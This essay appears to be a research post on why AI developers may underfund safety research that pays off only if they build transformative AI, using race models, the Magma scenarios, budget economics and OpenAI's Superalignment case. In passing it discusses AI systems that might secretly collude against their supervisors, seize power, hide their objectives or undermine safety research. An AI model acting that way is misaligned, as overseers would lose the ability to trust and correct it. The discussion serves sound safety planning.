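The maths is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n from the extra risk when it would have won anyway. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(en), or 1 (complete safety) if that exceeds 1.

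Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas at the highest enmity, e = 1. The larger μ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

| Importance of skill (μ) | Teams | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
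| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 8 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 12% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 1.6% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is in the last two rows, where each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks then, and with five teams the best one is less likely to be weak.

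Knowing more about teams' capabilities tends to increase the risk. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It is often most dangerous when every team knows everyone's capability, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. However, knowing only one's own capability can be more dangerous when enmity and the importance of skill are both low. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if teams know only their own capability and 67 percent if they know everyone's. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case.

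How much winning reveals about the winner's precautions also depends on what teams know about capability. If nobody knows any team's capability, all teams are equally careful and winning reveals nothing. If each team knows only its own, more capable teams choose more safety, so the winner is both the most capable and the most careful. With two teams and μ = 1, the winner runs a 67 percent risk of disaster, while a team picked at random would run a 75 percent risk if it won with the precautions it chose. In this case winning is evidence of greater care, the opposite of the winner's curse. If everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team, so a developer planning for that case should consider how close behind the second team will be.

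But the model rules out the main way the curse could arise, because its teams all feel the same enmity and know exactly how much risk each precaution removes. Real developers disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Suppose five of them put the chance that launching a system leads to catastrophe at 5, 10, 20, 30 and 35 percent, and the true chance is their average, 20 percent. The developer that says 5 percent has the least reason to hold back, so it is the most likely to launch first. This closely resembles the oil auction. A developer that expects to be in front should ask whether it will have got there by worrying less than the others and, if so, raise its estimate of the danger. Safety research then becomes more valuable to it, because there is more danger to remove.

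### Planning from inside a success

A developer can describe one successful future in detail and ask what it would need there, instead of adjusting probabilities one at a time. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, does this in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) for an imaginary company called Magma, a name he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to think that it can build transformative AI within a year by training a system on human feedback across many kinds of task. It also has between six months and two years for extra safety work before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system.

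Magma's own system might turn against people, which Karnofsky calls "action risk". If Magma holds back, somebody less careful might deploy such a system instead, which is "inaction risk". So Magma needs AI that is safe enough to use and capable enough to help reduce inaction risk, for instance by finding security holes before a hostile system does, or by doing alignment research that Magma can share with competitors.

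Starting from that position raises research questions that hardly matter to a company selling today's products. Magma would want AI systems to check one another's work, so it needs to know whether they would secretly cooperate against their supervisors. It would also want to know how its systems behave when they see a real chance to seize power, which ordinary use may never show. Some preparation is also slow. AI might find and patch a security flaw quickly, but developing a secure operating system could take much longer. Karnofsky thinks Magma might benefit a lot from taking many of these measures well beyond what a useful product would justify.

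However, the exercise assumes that Magma not only succeeds but also has time to spare, whereas a real developer might win by three weeks. If only one success in ten comes with a delay like Magma's, research that needs the delay is worth a tenth as much as it would be to Magma. The exercise also assumes that Magma relies on training methods from 2022, which is safer to assume if the developer's success depends on those methods, as in the Bayes example.

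Karnofsky gives no exact odds of an AI takeover in this scenario, but has little sympathy for anyone who puts them below 10 percent or above 90. The forecaster Eli Lifland and a co-author later made rough guesses about the same scenario. Lifland gave Magma a 25 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the co-author gave it 56 percent. To gauge how much extra effort would help Magma, they then imagined that half of the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared. Lifland thought this would remove 3 percent of the chance of avoiding catastrophe, with a range from 0.5 to 10 percent. The co-author's figure was 0.4 percent, with a range from 0.1 to 2 percent.

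That is a loss of about 0.75 percentage points on Lifland's numbers and 0.2 on the co-author's. With a $1 trillion stake and p at 20 percent, keeping half the field at work would be worth around $1.5 billion to a developer on the first estimate and $450 million on the second. The made-up control project, which gains a full point for $100 million, looks optimistic by comparison. Lifland explained the low figure by saying that most of the variation comes from how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody can change.

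These guesses date from before 2025, when AI did much less of the research at leading laboratories than it does now. Joshua Clymer's *Planning for extreme AI risks* (2025) also uses Magma, and AI doing research is central to its plan. It assumes that in under three years Magma will have AI that outperforms top human experts. If AI makes safety research ten times faster for eight months, it will produce more than six years' worth of progress at the old speed. Most of the safety work would then happen near the end, and the best use of the time before then is to prepare for it.

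Clymer turns this into rules for the period before AI has made AI software research about three times faster. Magma should build more capable systems at close to full speed and avoid safety work that would slow it by more than about 5 percent. It should put most of its safety resources into preparation rather than into making current systems safer. That preparation should mainly consist of warning people about the risks, getting ready to have AI do safety research, and building security strong enough to stop a government from stealing its models. Clymer presents the plan as an informal playbook and says he holds many of its rankings weakly. The advice to build at close to full speed also depends on Magma being the careful developer, and the oil auction gives any company a reason to doubt that it is.

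A developer that conditions on success can overlook one of Magma's options. Clymer allows that Magma might deliberately drop out of the race, partly to free up resources for safety and partly because giving up a leading position would make its warnings more believable. Preparing to drop out has value only if the developer gets near the front and then chooses not to succeed, so a company that counts only the futures where it builds transformative AI would give that preparation no value.

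### When does this become wishful thinking?

Any plan that starts with "assume we succeed" can look like a way of assuming the difficulties away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known version of this objection in "Death with Dignity" (2022), a mostly serious post published on April Fool's Day. Yudkowsky thought that humanity would very probably not survive advanced AI, and complained about people who respond by assuming whatever would make their own plan work. They reason that they lose nothing by assuming it, because everyone is doomed otherwise.

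But people rarely stop at one such assumption. They assume away each new unpleasant fact and don't keep count. If three independent assumptions each have a 30 percent chance of being true, there is only a 2.7 percent chance that all of them are. Suppose a plan would be worth $10 billion to a successful developer, but only if the developer has a year's lead, its AI supervisors don't collude, and its rivals agree to wait. If these conditions are independent and each has a 30 percent chance given success, V is $270 million. With p at 20 percent, the plan is worth $54 million today, so it isn't worth spending $100 million on.

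The assumptions might not be independent. If rivals are more likely to wait for a developer that is a year ahead, the chance that all three hold is higher than 2.7 percent. Yudkowsky's other objections don't depend on multiplying the probabilities. He argued that plans in a field this new usually work less well than they do on paper, and that desperate ones often do harm. They also, he said, use people and money that could have gone to work suited to the world as it probably is, where unexpected good luck would help only those who were ready for it.

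Jeffrey Ladish replied in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). In card games, an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win, and a good player who is far behind plays as if it will come. Ladish agrees that people shouldn't plan on "comfortable improbabilities", but distinguishes these from things that must go right for humanity to survive. He argues that it's reasonable to work on one of those necessary things even if the others will probably go wrong.

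The arithmetic supports that distinction. Suppose a good outcome requires three independent things, each with a 30 percent chance, so that its overall chance is 2.7 percent. Research that raises one of them to 40 percent raises the overall chance to 3.6 percent, a gain of 0.9 of a percentage point, which makes V $9 billion if the stake is $1 trillion. The research is valuable because it makes one of the necessary things more likely, whereas the $10 billion plan only assumed its three conditions. One commenter on Ladish's post fairly objected that card players know what their outs are and people working on AI don't. They may therefore mistake something that can't work for their only hope and overlook other options.

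A developer that conditions on its own success is also making an improbable assumption, but it explicitly accounts for the improbability by multiplying by p. It considers only the futures where it succeeds because the research pays off only in those. It doesn't have to assume a good outcome. Karnofsky's Magma succeeds in a world where the ordinary way of training its AI would produce a system that tries to overpower humanity.

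Assuming that alignment is easy is a different step, and it distorts V. Yudkowsky measures progress in *odds*, the chance of a good outcome divided by the chance of a bad one. Suppose a project raises the odds by a tenth, whatever they were before. In an easy world, where the odds start at 99 to 1, the chance of a good outcome rises by only 0.09 percentage points, because it was already 99 percent. In a very hard world, where the odds start at 1 to 1,000, it rises by 0.01 points. In a middling world, where the odds start even, it rises by 2.4 points, from 50 to 52.4 percent.

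With a $1 trillion stake, V is about $900 million in the easy world, $24 billion in the middling one and $100 million in the hard one. If the three are equally likely given success, the average is $8.3 billion. A developer that assumes the problem is easy will therefore value the project at about a ninth of that average, while one that plans only for the middling world will value it at nearly three times the average.

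Pessimism can also push the value below the cost. If there's a 99 percent chance of the hard world and a 1 percent chance of the middling one, V falls to about $340 million. With p at 20 percent, the project is worth $67 million today. Someone with those beliefs would do better to look for ways to stop anyone from building the system yet. MIRI, which had spent years on technical alignment research, moved in that direction in 2024, when it said policy and communications would probably become a higher priority than research.

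## Do budget processes undervalue it, and why?

A normal budget round gives managers little reason to calculate the expected value of research that pays off only if the company succeeds. Managers want to know how much a project will return, how soon, and how they'll be able to tell whether it's on track. This kind of research tends to do badly on all three, even when its expected value is high.

In an invented budget round, two teams each want the same $100 million of computing power. The product team would use it to speed up a coding assistant, which would bring in $116 million one year from now. The research team would study how to supervise systems stronger than any that exist. If the developer succeeds in six years, the result will be worth $1 billion then. The chance of success is 20 percent, so the expected payoff is $200 million. Discounted at the developer's 9 percent annual cost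 of capital, the research is worth $119 million today and the product work $106 million, so the research should win.

### The hurdle rate

If the finance department requires every project to return 15 percent, the research is worth only $86 million, less than it costs, while the product work is worth $101 million and just passes. The extra six percentage points compound every year, which is enough to get the research rejected even though nobody has misjudged p or V or double discounted.

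| Payoff arrives in | Value today of $100 at 9% | Value today of $100 at 15% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $92 | $87 | 5% |
| 3 years | $77 | $66 | 15% |
| 6 years | $60 | $43 | 27% |
| 10 years | $42 | $25 | 41% |

*Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) compares the required returns that managers mentioned on conference calls with what the managers thought their capital cost. A one-point fall in the cost of capital lowered required returns by far less than one point, because companies take many years to pass on a change. In finance textbooks, there should be no gap between the two rates, because a company that wants to maximise its value funds every project whose expected return beats its cost of capital, after allowing for risk. In slides on the same research, Gormsen and Huber attribute the "missing investment" in the United States between 2002 and 2019 to a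 growing gap between the two rates.

Gormsen and Huber's data cover companies in general, and leading AI developers don't publish their hurdle rates. The gap also isn't always a mistake. Gormsen and Huber link differences between companies to market power and riskiness, and a company with few competitors can delay a mildly profitable project with little fear of losing it to someone else. AI developers have less room to delay.

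A high hurdle rate also can't explain every refusal. The $100 million control project from earlier had an expected payoff of $2 billion. If that payoff comes in six years, only a hurdle rate above about 65 percent a year would rule the project out. A company that turns down a project like that probably doesn't believe the estimate of V, or never made one.

### Waiting for results

Reviews add a second problem. A company that reviews its spending every quarter has eight chances to cancel a two-year project. If the project has a 95 percent chance of surviving each review, it has only a 66 percent chance of reaching the end. A six-month product project with the same odds at each review has a 90 percent chance. Cancelling a research project partway saves the unspent money, but the work already done may be useless.

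The best evidence that long waits deter companies comes from cancer drugs. To show that a drug extends life, researchers usually have to follow patients until enough of them have died. That happens much sooner with late-stage cancer than with early-stage cancer, and prevention takes longest of all. Budish, Roin and Williams used this difference in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* and found that companies invest more in research that needs only short trials. They estimated that, because of the research this left undone, Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life.

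Companies may do less research on early-stage cancer because it is harder or more expensive to treat. According to Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds*, late-stage drugs are cheaper to develop, partly because they extend life for a shorter time, which also lets their trials finish sooner. But two comparisons suggest that the wait for results itself matters. The bias against patients with longer to live is much weaker in blood cancers, where regulators often accept a quicker measure than survival, such as a change in blood counts. It is also weaker in publicly funded trials than in private ones.

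Budish and colleagues offer two explanations. Companies may be short-sighted, or they may be responding sensibly to patents. A patent lasts for a fixed term that usually starts before the trials do, so a long trial leaves fewer years of protected sales. Under the second explanation, companies judge their own interests correctly, but patients still lose out. An AI developer faces no such patent deadline, though a secret method may lose its commercial value while the developer waits to use it.

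One remedy they analyse is a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurement that stands in for the result people care about. A good research milestone does the same. Nobody can yet test whether people can supervise an AI system far smarter than they are, but researchers can test whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as OpenAI's researchers did in an experiment published in December 2023. A manager can judge that sort of progress within a quarter or two.

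Surrogates can mislead. A drug may shrink a tumour without helping the patient live longer, and a method that works between two present-day models may fail on a system that understands it is being supervised. A team that has to meet a milestone every quarter will also drift towards questions it can answer in a quarter.

### Who argues for it in the meeting?

The head of the coding product will have a bad year if the chips go to the research instead. The research would not bring benefits for six years. By then its manager may have left, and the executive who refused to fund it may have been promoted for hitting this year's targets. No customer will complain if it never gets funded. Its funding therefore depends on somebody powerful who cares about it for reasons other than career incentives or customer pressure, and is at risk if that person leaves.

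OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented case. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023. Its leaders were co-founder Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher. The company said it had no way to control a system much smarter than people and wanted to find a way to do so within four years. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used "over the next four years".

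The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though people often remember it as a fifth of the company's total. It would therefore shrink as a share of the total whenever OpenAI bought more. If the total doubled every year and the team used its allowance evenly over four years, the team would get 5 percent of the company's compute in the first year and about 0.6 percent in the fourth.

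The schedule was unclear too. A source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said that nobody ever explained to the team how to calculate the 20 percent, and gave three possible readings. Here is roughly what the team would have been due after ten months under each, as a share of one year's compute at the July 2023 level.

| Reading of the pledge | Due by May 2024 |
|---|---|
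| 20 percent every year for four years | 17% |
| 5 percent every year for four years | 4% |
| 1 percent a year for three years, then the rest | 1% |

A researcher who took the first reading and an executive who took the last would have disagreed by a factor of twenty, and both could have cited the same sentence.

In practice the team had to go through the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said the team got far less compute than the pledge implied. Researchers could also apply for "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that came up between budget meetings. The same people said executives routinely rejected the team's requests. The team published some work, including the experiment with weak and strong models, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

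In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was back within days, and Sutskever never returned to work. The sources told Kahn that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and five of them said the shortage got worse afterwards. But another source said the team had struggled to get compute from the start. If so, losing Sutskever can't fully explain the shortage, because the budget process was already giving the team too little compute when it had a co-founder arguing for it.

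Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the Superalignment team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year into its planned four-year effort, and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups.

In a letter to US senators that summer, OpenAI said that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that it was still keeping it. The original announcement partly supports this. OpenAI had called the new team its main research bet but had also said that it expected many teams to contribute. However, in the announcement OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, while in the letter it promised it for "AI safety", which could include making today's chatbot less likely to give dangerous advice.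 That change matters here because, of the two, only work on aligning superintelligence depends on OpenAI's success to pay off. Under the pledge's wording, OpenAI has until July 2027 to use the compute, so nobody can yet show that it has broken the pledge as worded.

The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike said much the same under his own name. The public four-year promise therefore probably gave the team little protection when executives reopened the budget every three months.

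### What happened to the people and the work?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at the company were still there by August 2024. He described people "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

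Later teams with a long-range purpose have also been short-lived. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on whether it and the rest of the world were ready for AGI, left in October 2024 and announced that the company was splitting up the AGI Readiness team. In February 2026, OpenAI broke up its Mission Alignment team, which it had set up in 2024, and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist.

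The research didn't stop, though. Some former members of the Superalignment team continued similar projects elsewhere in OpenAI, and the company's current alignment teams combine long-range research with work on deployed models. Leike went to lead alignment research at Anthropic. A researcher who moves to a rival may do the world as much good as before, but OpenAI would lose most of the benefit of any method that Anthropic kept to itself.

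Combining long-range research with product work may be a sensible way to protect the research, because a team that fixes problems in this year's model has results to show at every review. But its manager can also move people from long-range research to urgent work without disbanding the team, so outsiders are less likely to notice. We can't tell from the number of teams whether OpenAI now does more or less of this research than it did in 2023.

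### Does selling shares to the public make it worse?

OpenAI was a private company controlled by a nonprofit at the time, so stock market pressure wasn't the cause. But a listed company has to report to investors every quarter, which could make its managers less patient.

Companies may choose to sell shares just after their best ideas have paid off, so simply comparing public and private companies wouldn't show how going public affects innovation. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), by the economist Shai Bernstein, uses stock market swings to compare companies that went public with similar ones that filed to do so but withdrew. Companies often withdraw because the market drops after they file, and a drop has little to do with the quality of one company's research.

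After going public, companies produced about as many patents as before, but citations to those patents, a common measure of importance, fell by around 40 percent relative to companies that stayed private. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed did less important work. The newly public companies still pursued innovation, but they changed their approach by hiring new inventors and buying more technology from outside.

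Buying research from outside works less well when the research is success-dependent. A drug company can buy a promising start-up, but a method for supervising one developer's unreleased models may need access that no start-up has. However, Bernstein found a smaller decline where the chief executive also chaired the board and was presumably harder to remove, so founders who keep control of their company may be able to resist some of the pressure.

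Anthropic is about to test this. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes to investors how it plans to balance its mission against profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. The seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, such as the election of the other directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees can jointly overrule the trust.

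This structure legally allows the directors to fund research that shareholders might not want, but it doesn't specify how much. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Public benefit is also much harder to measure than profit, and experts think the filing gives Anthropic wide freedom in how to measure it. The filing sets no number that would prevent a manager at the company from refusing a six-year safety project.

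Shareholders have some reason of their own to want the research. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns investors its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks. It also warns that its models increasingly do its safety research, that misaligned models could undermine that research, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better at hiding their objectives. An investor who takes this seriously should want the company to spend money on the problem. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound more like a normal company.

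If Anthropic turns down success-dependent research in the next few years, it will more likely be because other teams want the chips or managers doubt the results than because it lacks money. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it sold any shares to the public, and a $100 million project would use less than 0.1% of that.

It's much too early to see any effect of Anthropic's listing. Its shares started trading on November 19 and opened 34 percent above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Enthusiasm like that can make capital cheaper, which ought to favour long projects. But if Anthropic behaves like the companies that Gormsen and Huber studied, its managers may take years to lower the return they require. NBER's *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment* shows the same delay. Over longer periods,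 a company's discount rates reflect more of the change in its cost of capital.

### Why a strict budget might be right

Research that was refused funding may not have deserved it, though I've assumed so far that it did. A developer's executives have usually seen the proposal, unlike the rest of us. Research that nobody can check may be bad. A product team that is wrong about what users want finds out within weeks, but a team working on systems that don't exist yet can be wrong for years while still publishing interesting papers.

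Regular reviews can make such research worth starting. For example, a project might cost $50 million this year and $50 million next year, with a 50 percent chance that the idea behind it is sound. If the idea is sound, the result is worth $180 million today. Otherwise it's worth nothing. A developer that commits the full $100 million loses $10 million on average. If it can find out after the first year whether the idea is sound, and stops if it isn't, it gains $80 million half the time and loses $50 million the other half, an average gain of $15 million.

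That only works if the reviewers judge the project accurately. If they are right only half the time, the developer loses $30 million on average, which is worse than having no review. In this example, reviewers have to be right more than five times in six for the project to be worth starting. Quarterly reviews of a coding assistant may well be that accurate, but reviews of research on superhuman systems probably aren't, unless the team has found a good surrogate.

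The people who estimate V also benefit from making it large. A researcher who says that the fate of a trillion-dollar company depends on a project gets more chips than one who says that it might help a little. Managers know this and discount the estimates. The $100 million control project is worth funding as long as there's more than a one-in-20 chance that its $10 billion V is right, so a manager can be very sceptical of the estimate and still approve the project. But if researchers have learned to inflate every estimate tenfold or a hundredfold, even this test will approve too many projects.

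Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a version of the case for strictness when Leike resigned. They wanted tight feedback loops, rigorous testing, and more emphasis on models in development than on theories about future ones. Other critics, the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought in 2024 that the focus on AI's threat to humanity was overhyped and that AGI was still decades away, as Goldman reported. On that view, p is close to zero for any date a company plans for, and companies are right to refuse the research. That view is harder to hold now that Anthropic tells investors that its models do a growing share of its own research.

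Companies, like researchers, have an interest in the answer. Kokotajlo pointed out that companies have every incentive to conclude that their winning the race would be good for humanity. An executive who doubts a researcher's estimate of V should be just as suspicious of the company's reasons for using the same chips to develop AI faster.

There is also some evidence that long-range safety research has been useful before. Goldman notes that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models came from people mainly worried about future AGI. A budget that counted only the products those researchers could have forecast would have excluded this benefit. But their methods worked on existing models, which is the kind of evidence that defenders of strict budgeting ask for.

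### How to tell a mistake from good judgement

Either explanation could account for a low budget, so it would help more to know how a company treats projects that differ in only one respect. In the blood-cancer comparison, that difference is waiting time, and companies invest more when they can get an answer sooner. An AI developer could similarly ask outside experts to score proposals for quality without seeing how long each would take or which team wrote it. If long projects with high scores lose to short projects with lower ones, and the difference in expected value doesn't explain it, the process is at fault. If the rejected projects mostly have low scores, the managers are probably doing their job.

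Executives routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests for extra compute, but chips were scarce, and they may have turned down most requests from everybody. An 85 percent refusal rate for the team would need little explanation if the company-wide rate was 80 percent, but a lot if it was 20 percent. Nobody outside OpenAI has the actual rates, and without them the case is much better evidence of a weak promise than of a wrong decision about any particular project.

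A company's own bets on capability also depend on a future that nobody can check. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at the rate of its third quarter of 2026, and describes AI that improves AI as the core of the company's business plan. Revenue is growing quickly and the commitments will run for years, so they could pay off without transformative AI, but they still show that a developer can commit enormous sums based on an uncertain forecast. If its managers accept such a forecast from the people who build models and reject one of similar quality from the people who study how to control them, uncertainty does not explain the difference.

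Finally, a company can check how the projects it rejected turned out. Some will have gone ahead elsewhere, because researchers take their ideas with them when they leave. If those projects do about as well as the ones the company funded, its reviewers weren't adding much. The comparison takes years and must include the failures as well as the few famous successes, so the company has to record now what it rejects and why.

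## How do product metrics draw resources away from it?

Between the few budget meetings each year, researchers and managers decide every day what to work on, and they tend to choose work that will count in their favour. Product improvements show up in sales or user numbers within weeks, but results that matter only if the company builds transformative AI don't show up in those numbers.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied employers who want a worker to do several things but can measure some much better than others. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure, and said a fixed salary would be better. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a fixed salary can be better, because when two tasks compete for the same person's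 attention, a stronger reward for one pulls attention away from the other. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward for the other should be.

### A researcher's week

Suppose a researcher has five days to divide between a product and a long-range project that pays off only if the company succeeds. Spending d days on the product is worth $10,000 × √d to the company, and spending d days on the long-range project is worth $20,000 × √d, so each extra day on either one adds less than the day before. The company does best if the researcher spends one day on the product and four on the long-range project, for a total value of $50,000.

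The researcher will choose that split if they earn a fixed salary and care about the two kinds of work as much as the company does. If a bonus for product gains makes a dollar of product gain count k times as much to them as a dollar of long-range gain, they will instead spend (k/2)² days on the product for every day on the long-range project.

| How much a product gain counts (k) | Days on product | Days on long-range project | Product gain | Total value |
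|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bonus) | 1 | 4 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | $15,800 | $47,400 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 0.5 | $21,200 | $35,400 |

When k is 4, the product gain doubles while the total value falls by a fifth. A manager who sees only the product gain will think the bonus is working well.

Bonuses can also make people work harder. But if this one led the researcher to work a sixth day each week, the total would still be only $43,800. The researcher would have to do almost eight days' work a week to bring the total back to $50,000.

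The company could also offer a bonus for long-range results, but the measure behind it would be very unreliable. People dislike pay that depends on luck, so an employer has to pay them extra to accept it. In the model, this extra pay is ½rb²σ², where r is how much the worker dislikes risk, b is the size of the bonus per measured dollar, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. Doubling the typical error quadruples the extra pay. The error is very large for research on systems that nobody has built, so it may be cheaper to weaken the product bonus instead.

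That works only if the researcher wants to do the long-range project anyway. Someone who cared only about pay would have no particular reason to do it on a fixed salary.

Product metrics can draw chips away from this research more easily than they can draw away people's time. A bonus can persuade somebody to work longer, but it can't create more chips this quarter, so rewarding one use of chips can only take them from another. For example, Forlini reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) that Anthropic wants to keep improving its ratio of revenue to compute spending. In the second quarter of 2026, it had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, a ratio of 2.07.

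If Anthropic moved $100 million of compute from success-dependent research to customers who paid $200 million for it, the ratio would rise to 2.11, whether the research was worthless or worth $2 billion. Capability research also lowers the ratio at first, but can raise it later by producing a model that sells. Anthropic may not judge individual teams by this ratio, but a manager who did would have a reason to cut success-dependent research every quarter.

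### The "code red" at OpenAI

In December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI to improve ChatGPT. Google's new Gemini 3 model had beaten OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at writing code. By February 2026, ten current and former employees had said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times.

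Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said researchers who didn't work on language models often had their requests refused, or got too little compute to test their ideas. The teams behind the video model Sora and the image model DALL-E also felt short of resources. One former senior employee said people outside the main projects felt like "second-class" citizens.

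Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left the company in January after nearly seven years. He had helped create the o1 and o3 models, which were the basis for much of OpenAI's recent progress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He wanted to work on continual learning, which would let a model learn from new data without forgetting what it already knew. People close to him told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders turned down his requests for more compute and staff. A researcher whose work has never improved a product would probably have less chance than Tworek of getting those resources.

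However, the dispute was partly about science. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reportedly disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought the company's existing type of model was more promising. He might have refused the requests even if OpenAI had no product to protect.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected the employees' description. He said long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of the company's compute and investment, including hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. Both accounts could be true if Chen counts work on language models as foundational, since executives could then cut other projects without reducing the total. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that all research and development used only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Chen can be right about compute only if nearly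 all of that half went to long-term research, or if the split between research and other uses had changed by February.

Much of the work that lost resources to the code red was long-term capability research. Research on continual learning might have raised OpenAI's chance of success, and Sora was itself a product. The case therefore shows how a push to improve one product can draw resources away from other work, but it is weak evidence about research that pays off only if the developer succeeds. The Superalignment team's shortage of compute, which began long before the code red, is better evidence about that kind of research.

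Two others who left had studied AI's effects on people. Andrea Vallone's job included protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT, which two people familiar with her exit called an "impossible" mission. Her work would have been useful even if nobody ever built transformative AI. The economist Tom Cunningham suggested that OpenAI was moving from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

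### How much compute goes to research?

Despite these pressures, developers use a lot of their compute for research. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI with figures that Gan took from Anthropic's accounts and from earlier estimates.

| Developer and period | Research and development | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% | About 25% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | About 50% |
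| Anthropic, 2025, from press reports | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, 2025, from its accounts | Up to 100%, with free users and internal use | At most 38% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, from its accounts | Up to 100%, with free users and internal use | At most 27% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 79% | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% |

The rows from Anthropic's accounts cover only paying customers. At least 62 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and 73 percent in early 2026 went to everything else, including research, training, free users and the company's own use of its models.

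A high research share may just mean that a company has few customers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had only $27 million in revenue in the first half of 2025 and spent $9 million on compute to serve its customers, according to Epoch AI. Research spending can also rise while its share falls. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Research took a smaller share in 2025, but spending on it rose from about $5 billion to about $8 billion.

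Anthropic appears to give up sales in order to do research. It says demand for its compute has usually exceeded supply, and Gan infers that it values a chip used for research more than the revenue the chip could earn. That revenue is large. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If paying customers used at most 27 percent of the compute, each dollar spent on serving them brought in at least $6.70. So a company can keep resources in research despite its product metrics when its leaders think research will decide whether it wins.

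But most of that research is probably meant to make models more capable. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A company that believes this would spend heavily on research even if it did no success-dependent work.

Anthropic estimates that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. If that week was typical and 73 percent of all compute went to research, which ignores free users and internal use, safety would get 4.4 percent of the total. If a quarter of the safety work were success-dependent, a share I've made up, that work would get 1.1 percent, or about $98 million over six months. This rough guess is close to the cost of the control project in the earlier example. A company could therefore devote almost three quarters of its compute to research and still do very little success-dependent safety work.

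### Why might putting the product first be right?

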